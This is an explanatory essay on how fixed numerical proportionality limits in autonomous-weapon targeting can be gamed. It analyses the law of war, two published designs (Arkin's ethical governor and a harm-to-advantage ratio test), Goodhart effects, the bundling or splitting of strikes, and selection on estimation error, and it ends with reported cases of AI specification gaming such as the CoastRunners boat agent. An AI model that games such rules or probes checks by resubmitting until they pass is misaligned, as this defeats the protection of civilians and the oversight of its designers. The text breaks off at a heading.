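# How fixed proportionality limits in weapons can be gamed by optimizers and exploited by opponents

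## The proportionality rule and what happens when it becomes a number

The law of war's proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. In Afghanistan, NATO aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs on two tankers that the Taliban had stolen while they were carrying fuel for NATO. Germany's federal prosecutor decided in 2010 not to prosecute over the strike. Gillard (2018) summarizes the reasons in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for Chatham House. The prosecutor reasoned that the strike would keep the insurgents from using the fuel in their own vehicles or turning the tankers into vehicle bombs. It would also disrupt the Taliban's regional command for a while, because a high-level commander was present. The prosecutor concluded that even if the attackers should have anticipated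 several dozen civilian deaths, that toll would not have been disproportionate.

According to Gillard, the prosecutor did not say how many deaths would have been too many, and set no ratio for weighing bystanders against a commander. Armed forces and weapon designers have still tried to put numbers on the rule, because a number is quick to check and is the same for every officer. A harm ceiling is any fixed limit on the incidental harm an attack may cause. Incidental harm is the expected death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, from an attack on a military target.

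A numerical proportionality limit written into a weapon or targeting system can fail in two ways. An optimizer, meaning a system or organization that searches many options for the one that scores highest on a stated objective, may find attacks that satisfy the limit but defeat its purpose. An opponent who learns the limit may arrange people, objects or data to exploit it. There is no publicly documented case of an autonomous weapon gaming a proportionality limit in its own software, so the evidence comes from published designs, experiments on AI systems, and the record of armies whose human staff worked with casualty numbers.

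### What the law requires

The proportionality rule is written in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack when the foreseeable incidental harm, meaning civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this test twice, requiring those who plan an attack not to launch it if they expect excessive harm, and to cancel or suspend it if the excess becomes apparent later. Some states have not joined the treaty, but there is general agreement that the rule is also customary law. Gillard treats it as binding in civil wars as well as wars between states.

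The word "incidental" limits the rule to attacks on military objectives. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful however few it would harm, so no harm ceiling can make it acceptable. For attacks on military objectives, the rule requires the attacker to estimate the incidental harm and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

Gillard counts any death, injury or damage that would not happen but for the attack and that a reasonable person in the planner's place would have foreseen, regardless of the number of causal steps. If bombs disable a power station, the water-purification plant then stops, and people fall ill from dirty water, their illness belongs in the estimate as long as a planner could reasonably foresee each step. She excludes harm caused by someone else's conduct rather than by the physical effects of the attack, such as when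 the opponent executes people in retaliation. An unlikely harm still counts, but it carries less weight. Past events also affect the weight, so damage to a water-treatment plant counts for more where earlier attacks have already damaged others.

Military advantage is the concrete and direct military gain expected from the attack. Political benefits, weaker morale among the enemy's civilians and speculative gains do not count. The expected gain is also smaller when the attack is more likely to fail. In the case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal argued that a planner should weigh a target's value relative to the likelihood of destroying it. Many states add that they assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little until the neighbouring sites are also destroyed, in which case the strikes should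 be assessed together. Gillard adds that advantage and harm must be assessed over the same set of strikes, so a planner who credits one strike with the gain from a whole operation must also count the whole operation's civilian harm.

The treaty gives no guidance on the remaining term, "excessive". Gillard takes two clear cases from military manuals. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city centre would be excessive, but an air strike on an ammunition depot would not be if the only civilian nearby were a farmer ploughing a field. For cases in between, a commander applies what she describes as a wide but not indeterminate standard, in good faith and on reasonably available information.

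Courts have hardly made the proportionality rule more precise. In the Gotovina case, the trial judges found that firing twelve 130-millimetre shells from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment where the Serb leader Milan Martić was thought to be had put civilians at excessive risk. A majority of the appeals judges faulted that analysis because it did not concretely assess the military advantage or include findings on the resulting damage or casualties. Neither chamber said how many shells, or how many people at risk, would have been acceptable.

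Armed forces have elaborate methods for estimating collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm expected from a given munition, target, place and time. Gillard recommends such methods, but in her view no mechanical formula can decide whether that harm is excessive. Some legal writers do not accept that a person must make this decision. They hold that the rules on precautions require an analysis but not a human analyst, so a machine might one day carry it out as well as a commander. A fixed ceiling is a problem under either view, because comparing an estimate with a constant is not the weighing that either side has in mind.

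### The separate duty of precaution

An attack that is not excessive may still be unlawful. Article 57 also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions when choosing means and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, incidental harm. They must give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. Under Article 57(3) in the ICRC text, when several targets would yield a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

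Suppose a harm ceiling allows ten expected civilian deaths and the target is an ammunition store beside a market. The planners estimate that a strike at noon would kill nine civilians, while the same bomb at three in the morning would kill one and achieve almost the same military result. Both attacks are within the ceiling. But if waiting is feasible, the noon attack breaches the duty to minimize harm, whether or not nine deaths would be excessive, because the planners could have spared eight people by waiting.

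A number of states read "feasible" as what is practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, military as well as humanitarian. On that reading, the night attack in this example is not a feasible alternative if trucks are going to empty the store by dusk.

The duty also matters for repeated attacks. A ceiling of ten per strike allows fifty strikes at nine each. Under the rule of proportionality, the harm from separate attacks isn't added together either. The Yugoslavia tribunal once suggested that a long series of doubtful attacks might become unlawful through their cumulative harm, but Gillard finds little, if any, support for this. She thinks repeated high harm instead raises the question of whether the attacker was taking the precautions that Article 57 requires. A force that relies on the ceiling alone therefore leaves out the part of the law most likely to address such a pattern.

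The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention once somebody has activated them. The user does not know exactly what such a weapon will strike, or when, or where, and both harm and advantage can change before it does. The ICRC therefore holds that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would comply with the law. In its view, technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves discharge the duty of precaution, and instructions issued before the attack are not enough on their own, given the continuing duty to cancel. If another feasible weapon would let a person step in and reduce the harm, the law may require that weapon. By the same reasoning, a ceiling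 loaded before launch is an advance instruction that may help but cannot replace the choice of weapon or the ability to call off the attack.

### Kinds of ceiling

A ceiling can be an absolute count, which allows the same number of expected deaths whatever the target. It can also be a ratio, which limits harm per unit of military advantage and therefore requires a numerical score for advantage. A third approach sets a separate limit for each type of target, allowing more deaths in a strike on a command post, for example, than in one on an ammunition store.

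The form of the limit can determine whether an attack is allowed. Suppose an attack on an ammunition store is expected to kill six civilians, and planners score its military advantage at 2 points. A ceiling of ten deaths allows the attack. A ceiling of two deaths per point blocks it, because the attack would cause three deaths per point. A table that allows five deaths for an ammunition store also blocks it, unless an analyst relabels the store as a command post, for which the table allows fifteen.

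Of these, the ratio comes closest to the wording of the law, because it relates harm to advantage. But using it means assuming that both can be measured on one scale and that twice the advantage justifies twice the deaths, and nothing in the Protocol supports that. A count leaves out advantage. An allowance per type fixes the value of the advantage beforehand, although the ICRC points out that the gain from destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. For example, destroying a radar that covers tonight's flight path gains more now than it would next week, when the aircraft have gone.

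Ceilings also differ in their effect. Some permit an attack when the estimate is low enough, while others only require a more senior officer's approval when it is too high. The second kind includes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), a limit on expected civilian deaths that the United States and some of its allies have used as a policy tool, not a legal standard. If the estimate is below the NCV, the officer must in principle still decide whether the harm would be excessive.

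In practice the difference may shrink. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, observes that below the cut-off a strike may go ahead without higher approval or further steps to ensure its legality. She also warns of anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgments towards it. A commander who starts from a cut-off of ten may come to treat eight as modest, whatever the target. Dorsey presents this as a risk and does not measure it in commanders. If approval is faster below the cut-off, staff in a hurry also have a reason to keep their estimates just under it.

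Policy limits can also be far stricter than the law. For its operation in Libya, NATO set a civilian casualty allowance of zero. An attack can exceed such a strict limit and still be lawful, or stay within a generous one and still be unlawful. A low limit used alongside the legal assessment can protect people whom the law alone would leave exposed, but a limit becomes a problem when it replaces that assessment.

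### The problem an optimizer solves

Written for a machine, the task becomes a short piece of mathematics:

maximize A(x) subject to H(x) ≤ C

Here x ranges over the available attacks, A(x) is the score for military advantage, H(x) is the collateral damage estimate and C is the harm ceiling. The attacks can differ in target, timing and weaponeering, which is the choice of munition, fuse, angle and aim point to get a desired effect. The formula applies directly when the limit is a count. If the limit is a ratio, C grows with A(x), and if the limit varies by target type, C depends on the target's label.

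Each term leaves something out. The score A(x) stands in for an advantage that depends on other operations and on the chance of success. If designers fix the scores beforehand, the optimizer will pursue a target that no longer matters. The estimate H(x) covers only the harms its designers chose to count. A model that forecasts deaths from blast and fragments omits injuries, ruined homes, and the illness that follows when the water plant stops working. H(x) is also usually a single figure, and an average of five deaths can describe either five near-certain deaths or a one-in-twenty chance of a hundred. The constant C does not vary with advantage, so a limit of ten allows nine deaths even when the target is a single truck.

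Expressing the proportionality rule as an inequality leaves out the duty of precaution. In constrained optimization, a limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero, meaning that a small change in the limit would not change the best score. As long as the estimate stays below C, sparing one more person does not improve the score. In the ammunition store example, if the noon attack has an advantage of 100 and the night attack 98, the optimizer picks noon. This results in eight additional deaths for a gain of two points, and the optimizer would make the same choice for a hundredth of a point. This can happen even when the data and code contain no errors.

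A rule closer to Article 57 would first discard attacks whose harm is excessive, then choose the attack with the least expected harm from those with roughly the best advantage. This would select the night attack. But applying "excessive" and "roughly" requires the judgments that the ceiling was meant to remove, and the rule still relies on estimates.

### Specification gaming and Goodhart effects

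Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective or rule while defeating its author's intent. The noon attack is an example. Its estimate is accurate and it obeys the ceiling, yet it needlessly kills people whom the ceiling's author presumably wanted to protect. A search that ranks attacks by advantage selects this attack without any deceit or intention.

The estimate itself causes further problems. A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when optimizing a measure or using it for control weakens its link to what it stands for. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cannot act on the true goal directly, so sets a threshold on a proxy and permits every state of the world above it. A harm ceiling works the same way, except that it permits estimates below the threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant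 distinguish four ways in which the proxy can diverge from the goal.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the error. In targeting, this means that the attacks that pass under a ceiling will disproportionately be ones whose harm was underestimated. Suppose a hundred candidate attacks each have a true expected toll of twelve deaths, and an estimator is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three. About twenty-five of the attacks will pass a ceiling of ten, and the estimator will have underestimated the expected deaths from every one of them, even though it is unbiased overall. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

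Extremal effects arise when selection leads an optimizer into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a model of building occupancy fitted to data from ordinary weeks might estimate that an apartment block is almost empty when displaced families have filled its basement. The search then picks the block because the estimate is low. More data from ordinary weeks would not fix this.

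In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measurement and the quantity it estimates. For example, if a force estimates occupancy by counting active mobile phones and then destroys a phone mast, its estimate for the whole district falls even though everyone is still at home.

The adversarial variant requires another party with different goals. An opponent who learns that the ceiling is ten can shield an ammunition store by keeping a dozen civilians beside it, although the Protocol forbids this. The other party can also be someone in the attacker's own headquarters. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", in which an incentive meant to align people with the regulator's measure gives them a reason to manipulate it. The name comes from a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A targeting cell whose superiors judge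 it by the number of approved strikes has the same kind of incentive.

These are definitions with simple models attached, and the paper contains no military data, so it can show how a ceiling might fail but not how often that happens. According to the paper, the danger depends on how much optimization is applied to the proxy. The invented figures above illustrate this. An officer who checks a single attack with a true expected toll of twelve has about a one-in-four chance of a false pass. Software that tries ten such attacks with the same ceiling and estimator, and with independent errors, has a more than nine-in-ten chance of finding at least one false pass.

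### Telling a precaution from a gamed estimate

Planners often should lower the estimate. Suppose the ceiling is ten, and a staff starts with an estimate of fourteen and changes the bomb, the hour or the aim point until the estimate is eight. The staff may be doing what Article 57 requires, or it may only be lowering the number. A change of timing, munition or description is a real precaution if it lowers expected harm, but gaming if it lowers only the estimate or changes only the category.

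"Expected harm" here means the harm that a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This definition comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, as Gillard reports it. The figure on the screen is an estimate produced by a particular method, and either can change without the other.

Using a smaller bomb with a delayed fuse that buries the blast is a precaution if fewer bystanders would die. Switching to a munition for which the software has no fragmentation data lowers the estimate without protecting anyone. Striking at three in the morning protects people who work at a market but puts more people at risk at an apartment block, where everyone is asleep inside. A strike in the ten minutes after the surveillance drone leaves may have a lower count of visible civilians, even though the same civilians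 are still there. Calling an ammunition store a command post raises the number of deaths allowed from five to fifteen without changing anything on the ground.

New evidence can properly lower an estimate of harm. If a second source shows that the residents left yesterday, a well-informed person would now expect less harm, so the lower figure is a correction. A new label can also be a correction. If the store really does house a headquarters, the anticipated advantage has changed and the commander should weigh it again. Other changes are only partly justified. Suppose a different aim point reduces expected deaths from fourteen to thirteen, but the estimate drops from fourteen to eight. One death of that reduction comes from a real precaution, and the other five are an artefact of the method. The attack falls below the ceiling of ten only because of the artefact.

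The test does not depend on intent, so it applies equally to a tired analyst, an ambitious staff and a search algorithm. It requires a second estimate of harm from a source the optimizer has not searched against, because an auditor who has only the system's own output will see the number fall from fourteen to eight in every one of these cases.

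## Two published designs that turn proportionality into a pass-or-fail test

Researchers have published designs for software that would apply the proportionality rule inside a weapon, and two of these designs give enough detail to work through by hand. One compares a category of harm with a table, and the other divides harm by advantage and compares the result with a constant. Unlike a simple ceiling, both also try to reduce harm below the limit, but their methods differ from what the law requires.

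### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a software component that checks each lethal action a robot proposes before the command reaches its weapons. The US Army Research Office supported the work, and the team built a prototype in a simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The name refers to the governor that keeps a steam engine within set bounds. The design assumes the robot can reliably tell combatants from non-combatants. The robot's perception software gives each object a class and a degree of certainty, and before the mission somebody sets the certainty required for an attack.

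The governor stores its rules as logical statements. Prohibitions forbid an attack under stated conditions, for example when the target is close to a cultural landmark. Obligations require one, as in "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Rules that come from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. For each proposed attack, the procedure runs as follows:

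1. It starts only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility.
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack. One is enough, and without one the robot does not fire.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position whose estimated damage is acceptable for that target.

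The fifth step contains the proportionality test. Each target has a military necessity level from 1 to 5, and a table gives the collateral damage permissible at each level: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. The table sets no upper limit on "high", so at level 5 only the prohibitions restrain the attack.

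The software starts with the most effective weapon. It checks every release position from which that weapon would neutralize the target, discards those that violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated damage. If the table permits that damage, the search ends. Otherwise the software repeats this with the next most effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. The procedure minimizes damage only across release positions for one weapon, although the accompanying text describes it as maximizing the chance of success while minimizing collateral damage. It never compares an acceptable bomb with a smaller weapon that might harm fewer people.

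One of the two demonstrations shows the difference. A simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The mission's targets have a necessity level of 2. The governor permits the attack after finding a release position for a GBU-12 that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi.

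In the report's sample weapon data, which are also hypothetical, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of neutralizing a small convoy and can injure non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the taxi was more than 20 feet from the missiles' impact points, they could have spared its occupants. Four missiles with independent chances of success would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. A commander might reasonably refuse to accept that drop from 90%, because the duty of precaution takes military success into account, but might accept it for a low-priority convoy. The algorithm does not consider this trade-off, because the bomb has already passed the proportionality test.

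The prohibition on attacking hospitals also has a gap. In the demonstration, a release position violates it when the circle of structural damage covers the hospital. For the GBU-12, that circle has a radius of 500 feet, but the bomb can injure non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away. A bomb that lands 600 feet from the hospital would therefore satisfy the prohibition even though it could injure patients. Those patients could count only in the damage estimate, where a high enough necessity level would outweigh them.

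When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the failed constraint to the robot's planning software, which may then propose something else. The report helps an operator understand why the robot did not fire, but it also identifies which condition the planner would have to change. A planner that keeps revising an attack until the governor accepts it is optimizing against the rule, even if its designers did not think of it as an optimizer. The demonstrations do not test this behavior, because the prototype's simulated drone resumes its mission after a block.

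Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he could not say whether the US Defense Department would use the architecture. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. The 2009 prototype avoids most of that problem by taking the necessity level and the table as given.

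### The ratio design of Kwik, Zurek and van Engers

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a hypothetical targeting system modelled on the steps a military staff follows to plan an attack. They describe their aim as exploratory and do not claim that every part could be built today. The system generates candidate plans, each combining a target, a weapon and a method of delivery. It predicts each plan's results, scores them for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm (IH), and applies a series of tests.

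The proportionality test calls plan x legal if

IH(x) / MA(x) ≤ p

and illegal otherwise. The constant p marks the point at which harm becomes excessive, and the paper gives no value for it. Any value would depend on how the designers score advantage. If they doubled every advantage score and kept the same p, the effect would be the same as doubling p, so the people who set the scale also set the limit.

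A minimization rule then selects the plan with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. When two plans have approximately equal advantage, a separate rule for Article 57(3), which concerns the choice between targets, selects the one with less harm. Further filters remove plans that violate weapons treaties or fall short of the commander's goals. If several plans remain, the system ranks them by military advantage.

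Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, develop the same framework in more detail. They leave the commander responsible for the attack and allow each test to run as a separate module, so a commander could, for example, delegate only harm minimization. They see the main difficulty as scoring the results rather than balancing the scores. The scores could come from a formula based on weapon data and the numbers of people and objects present, or from a model trained to predict how people label example outcomes.

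They point out that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is less clear whether the death of a health worker is graver than that of a farmer. Equally reasonable commanders may also disagree about whether the same attack is excessive, which is a problem for a single p. Suppose reasonable commanders would set p anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. If the designers choose 0.5 because some reasonable commander would accept it, a system that maximizes advantage will use this most permissive judgment in every attack where that gains an advantage, while human commanders would not all do so.

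The 2023 version also shows how much can depend on small mathematical details. It replaces "approximately equal" in the Article 57(3) rule with exact equality, so two targets with advantages of 100 and 98 would never trigger the rule, even if attacking one would kill eight more people than attacking the other. The printed proportionality formula also appears to be reversed. It passes a plan if the plan's military advantage is no more than p times a civilian welfare score, which falls as harm rises. If the welfare score is one divided by harm, p is 0.5 and harm is 1, an advantage of 0.4 passes and an advantage of 8 fails. This is probably a slip, since the surrounding text describes the test correctly. Nallur similarly warns that a single typing error could reverse the priorities of a different robot, one programmed with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

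Zurek and colleagues first drop any result whose probability is below a threshold for a "reasonable chance". They then calculate expected values by multiplying each remaining result by its probability and adding the products. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a bomb has a 40% chance of hitting one of ten houses and killing all ten people inside it. If the designers treat "a house is hit" as one result, the system counts four expected deaths. If they list the ten houses separately, with a 4% chance for each, the system drops all ten results and counts no deaths. Under the law, unlikely harm still counts, regardless of how the designers divide it into results.

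*Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and two others, 2022) presents a weighting model for comparing harm with advantage. According to the Asser Institute (2023), Woodcock later concluded that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and qualitative judgments that proportionality requires. Maathuis (2026) observes that computational tools often treat proportionality as a static threshold or a linear trade-off. Her own *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* encodes operational rules in a system that learns from rewards. One version counts psychological harm, and another leaves it out.

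### What the ratio test and the minimization rule select

Suppose p is 0.5, harm is the expected number of civilian deaths, and advantage is a score in points. A system is considering the following plans:

| Plan | Advantage | Harm | Harm / advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack the target on an open road | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B: attack the same target at home | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C: attack a major headquarters | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
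| D: attack a nearly empty guard post | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All four pass the proportionality test. If only A and B are available, a system that maximizes advantage picks B, which adds two points of advantage over A and causes four more expected deaths. That is two deaths per additional point, four times the rate that p allows. B still passes because the test uses the average over all ten points, and the first eight added only one expected death.

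The minimization rule of Kwik and colleagues picks A, as most readers of the law would probably want, but it does so because of the ratio, not because A kills fewer people. The rule picks C over A if C is available, despite C's ten expected deaths, and picks D over everything else if D is available, although D achieves almost nothing.

The law's duty to minimize harm does not require planners to compare most of these plans. The Article 57(2) duty on the choice of means and methods applies to A and B, which are two ways of attacking the same person. The planners would ask whether A is feasible, including whether the target is likely to escape before reaching the road, and whether A would achieve enough of the same result. Article 57(3) would require them to compare the guard post with the headquarters only if the two offered a similar military advantage, and scores of 1 and 100 are not similar.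 A commander may attack the headquarters, the person on the road, both or neither, if each attack is lawful. Neither duty requires the commander to look for the lowest ratio.

Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because, they note, a commander does not have to accept a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. Dividing by advantage is one way to express this. The ratio may work reasonably well when the plans are close alternatives, but across unrelated targets it can favour a large attack over a small one or a trivial attack over a useful one.

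Running the filters in parallel can also make the system reject every plan. Suppose the commander's goals require an advantage of at least 5. Plan D fails the goals filter but still eliminates plan A, which meets the goals, in the minimization test. The system then finds no acceptable attack even though A is available. Designers could fix this by applying the goals filter first, but the example shows that the result depends on which plans are compared with each other.

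A planner can also exploit this dependence by leaving A off the list. The minimization rule will then select B, the only plan left for that target. Zurek and colleagues assume that some mechanism can generate the candidate plans, but do not specify one. If the same optimizer generates the candidates and is scored on military advantage, it can raise its score by leaving out the safer alternatives. An auditor would therefore need to examine the plans the system did not propose, as well as the one it chose.

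### Bundling and splitting

The result of a ratio test also depends on how the planner divides military action into attacks. When p is 0.5, a strike on a truck depot with an expected harm of 4 and an advantage of 2 fails, because its ratio is 2. A strike on a command post has an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 10. If the planner submits both strikes as one attack, the total harm is 5 and the total advantage is 12, so the ratio is about 0.42 and the combined attack passes.

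This works because the command post strike uses much less than its allowance. With an advantage of 10, the test would permit five deaths, and the strike is expected to cause one. That leaves four, which is enough to cover the truck depot, which exceeds its own allowance by three. The bombs and the people near them are the same as before. An optimizer that maximizes advantage would favor the package because the depot adds two points.

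The minimization rule would stop this if the command post strike were also listed by itself, because that strike's ratio of 0.1 is lower than the package's. But if the planner submits only the package, the rule cannot split it into individual strikes. Kwik and colleagues define a plan broadly enough that either choice seems possible.

Absolute ceilings create the opposite incentive, to split targets. Suppose an attack on a large supply base is expected to kill nine people, and the ceiling is five per attack. A planner can divide the base into a northern half, with five expected deaths, and a southern half, with four. Both attacks pass, although the expected total is still nine deaths.

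Bundling strikes does not help evade an absolute ceiling, because adding another strike can only increase the harm. If advantages simply add up, splitting an attack does not help evade a ratio limit either. The ratio of a combined attack lies between the ratios of its parts, so if the whole exceeds p, at least one part must too. A designer might therefore apply both limits, which would catch some cases. However, the package of depot and command post satisfies both a ratio of 0.5 and a ceiling of five deaths. So would the two halves of the supply base, if the base has an advantage of 18 spread evenly over the expected deaths.

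A force could instead add up the expected deaths from all strikes on the same objective within a day. This would stop the planner from dividing the supply base, unless the planner could register the halves as separate objectives or postpone one strike until after midnight.

### What counts as one attack

The law does not clearly require each strike to be assessed by itself, which makes bundling harder to prohibit. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* describes proportionality as a judgment that the attacking force makes for each individual attack, with no numerical threshold for a whole conflict. That standard leaves open how many strikes can belong to one attack. Gillard reports that many states assess military advantage from the attack "as a whole".

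The case for a narrow reading rests on the words "concrete and direct". If a planner can credit a strike with the benefits of a large operation, almost any strike can look valuable. Assessing each strike alone also makes it harder to hide a bad strike among good ones. But a bombing raid that draws enemy reserves away from a landing beach may destroy nothing important, so assessing it alone would miss its purpose. Supporters of the wider reading can cite the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which refers to the "overall" military advantage in its definition of the corresponding war crime. That definition also requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive and concerns criminal liability, so it does not necessarily settle what Additional Protocol I requires of planners.

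Gillard's condition that harm and advantage must cover the same set of strikes does not prevent bundling. The package of depot and command post meets this condition because the planner has counted all of the harm and all of the advantage from both.

The Protocol does restrict some packages. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate and distinct military objectives in a city, town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. This rule would matter if a planner proposed to bomb the whole area between the depot and the command post. It less clearly prohibits two accurate strikes that share an entry in a targeting database, since each strike is still aimed at a separate objective.

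A better test is how much advantage the force would lose by leaving out one strike. Suppose the depot and command post are unrelated. Leaving out the depot would lose two points and avoid four expected deaths, so its ratio is 2 within the package, just as it was alone. Now suppose the depot is instead a radar site that protects the command post. With the radar still working, the strike on the command post would probably fail, so its expected advantage is only 3. Attacking both still has an advantage of 12. Because the command post strike depends on the radar strike, leaving out the radar would lose nine points to avoid four expected deaths. The radar strike's ratio is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44, which passes.

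This test would be consistent with the main argument for assessing an attack as a whole, and it would remove the benefit of bundling unrelated strikes. But the law does not prescribe it, and it also requires estimating what the operation would achieve without each strike. A planner who wants to justify striking the depot could exaggerate its connection to the rest of the operation. An auditor could at least ask for evidence of that connection, which a combined ratio conceals.

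### Selection on estimation error

The examples so far assume accurate estimates. If the estimates have random errors, an optimizer can defeat a ceiling by trying many plans, because of the regressional Goodhart effect.

Suppose a plan's true expected harm is 8 deaths, the ceiling is 5, and the estimator's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The plan passes only if the estimate is at least three deaths too low, which happens 6.7% of the time. If the optimizer tries 20 such plans with independent errors, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.933²⁰, or about 75%. The estimates that pass average about 4.1, roughly half the true figure. If a safer plan with less military advantage is also available, a system that maximizes advantage will choose the underestimated plan.

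This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If half of the variance in the errors comes from a source that all 20 plans share, such as an outdated population map, the chance that at least one plan passes falls to about 41%. If the plans share the whole error, the chance falls to 6.7%, and either all 20 pass or none do. Real plans for one target would probably share some errors but not others, since they may use the same population data but different blast models or times of day.

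The problem also affects searches that try to reduce harm. Arkin's algorithm keeps the release position with the lowest estimated damage. If 20 positions all have a true expected harm of 8 and independent errors as above, the lowest estimate will average about 4.3, so the search will appear to save nearly four lives even though the positions are equally dangerous. When positions do differ, minimizing estimated harm is worthwhile because it will often find a safer one, but the lowest estimate will still tend to overstate the improvement.

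### Technical remedies

One response is to compare the ceiling with an upper bound on expected deaths instead of the central estimate. In this example, a one-sided 95% bound is about 3.3 deaths above the central estimate, so a plan passes only if its central estimate is below about 1.7. A plan with a true expected harm of 8 deaths then passes less than 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 such plans passes falls from 75% to under 2%.

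The margin also blocks many plans that should pass. A plan with a true expected harm of 4 would pass 69% of the time without the margin and only 13% with it. A force may accept these rejections as a matter of policy, particularly if it can narrow the margin by gathering better information. But the margin must grow with the number of plans searched. Among 1,000 plans with a true expected harm of 8, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 56%, even with this margin.

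An upper bound also depends on knowing how wrong the estimates can be. If the software calculates a separate margin for each plan, the optimizer will favour plans whose margins are too narrow. And if the model leaves out displaced families in basements, its error is systematic rather than random. A wider margin might cover that error, but the calculation doesn't ensure that it will.

A second estimator could also check the selected plan. If its errors are independent of the first estimator's, it will pass a plan with a true expected harm of 8 only 6.7% of the time. Among 20 such candidates, the optimizer finds a plan that the first estimator wrongly passes 75% of the time, so the chance that both estimators pass a bad plan is about 5%. If the optimizer may submit only one plan, that chance cannot exceed 6.7%, however many plans it searches.

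That protection weakens if the optimizer can keep submitting plans until one succeeds. The chance that at least one plan passes both estimators is about 8.6% with 20 candidates and about 99% with 1,000. Repeated submission lets the optimizer select for plans that pass the second estimator as well as the first. The second estimator's operators should limit resubmissions and withhold the detailed reasons for failure from the optimizer, even though human investigators may need those reasons later.

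The two estimators must also use different evidence. If both infer the number of residents from the same phone records, they may make the same mistake. Kwik and colleagues already require the system to repeat its legal tests up to the moment of attack. Repeating them could reveal an error if the system uses new surveillance, but running the same model on the same data would reproduce the error.

Designers could also subtract a penalty for harm below the ceiling. With p at 0.5, a natural penalty is two points per expected death, because p requires two points of advantage to justify one death. Plan A then scores 8 − 2 = 6 and plan B scores 10 − 10 = 0, so the optimizer picks A. The command post alone scores 8, but adding the truck depot reduces the score to 2, so the optimizer drops the depot. The trivial plan D scores 0.9. The penalty corrects these choices because it applies to each additional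 death, not just to the average.

Like the ratio test, the two-point penalty requires someone to choose an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian lives. A force that considered even one avoidable death unacceptable might want a much higher penalty. The penalty also does not make an excessive attack lawful, so proportionality must still be judged separately.

A penalty does not correct estimation errors, and it can make the optimizer more strongly favor plans with underestimated harm. Under a ceiling alone, an estimate of 4.9 deaths is as good as an estimate of 1. With a penalty of two points per death, underestimating harm by four deaths adds eight points to a plan's score, so among equally valuable plans with the same true harm, the optimizer will choose the one with the largest underestimate. A designer who adds the penalty therefore has a greater need for a second estimator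 that the optimizer cannot repeatedly test.

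## Experiments on AI systems that meet a rule's wording and miss its purpose

A person can find the loopholes in Arkin's governor and in the ratio test by working through the designs on paper, but only experiments can show whether a learned system would find and use such loopholes. Researchers have run many of these experiments since 2025, mostly on software and office work rather than weapons.

An early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it outscored human players. This was specification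 gaming, but unlike in many of the newer experiments, the agent had no safety rule to get around.

### Coding agents and their tests

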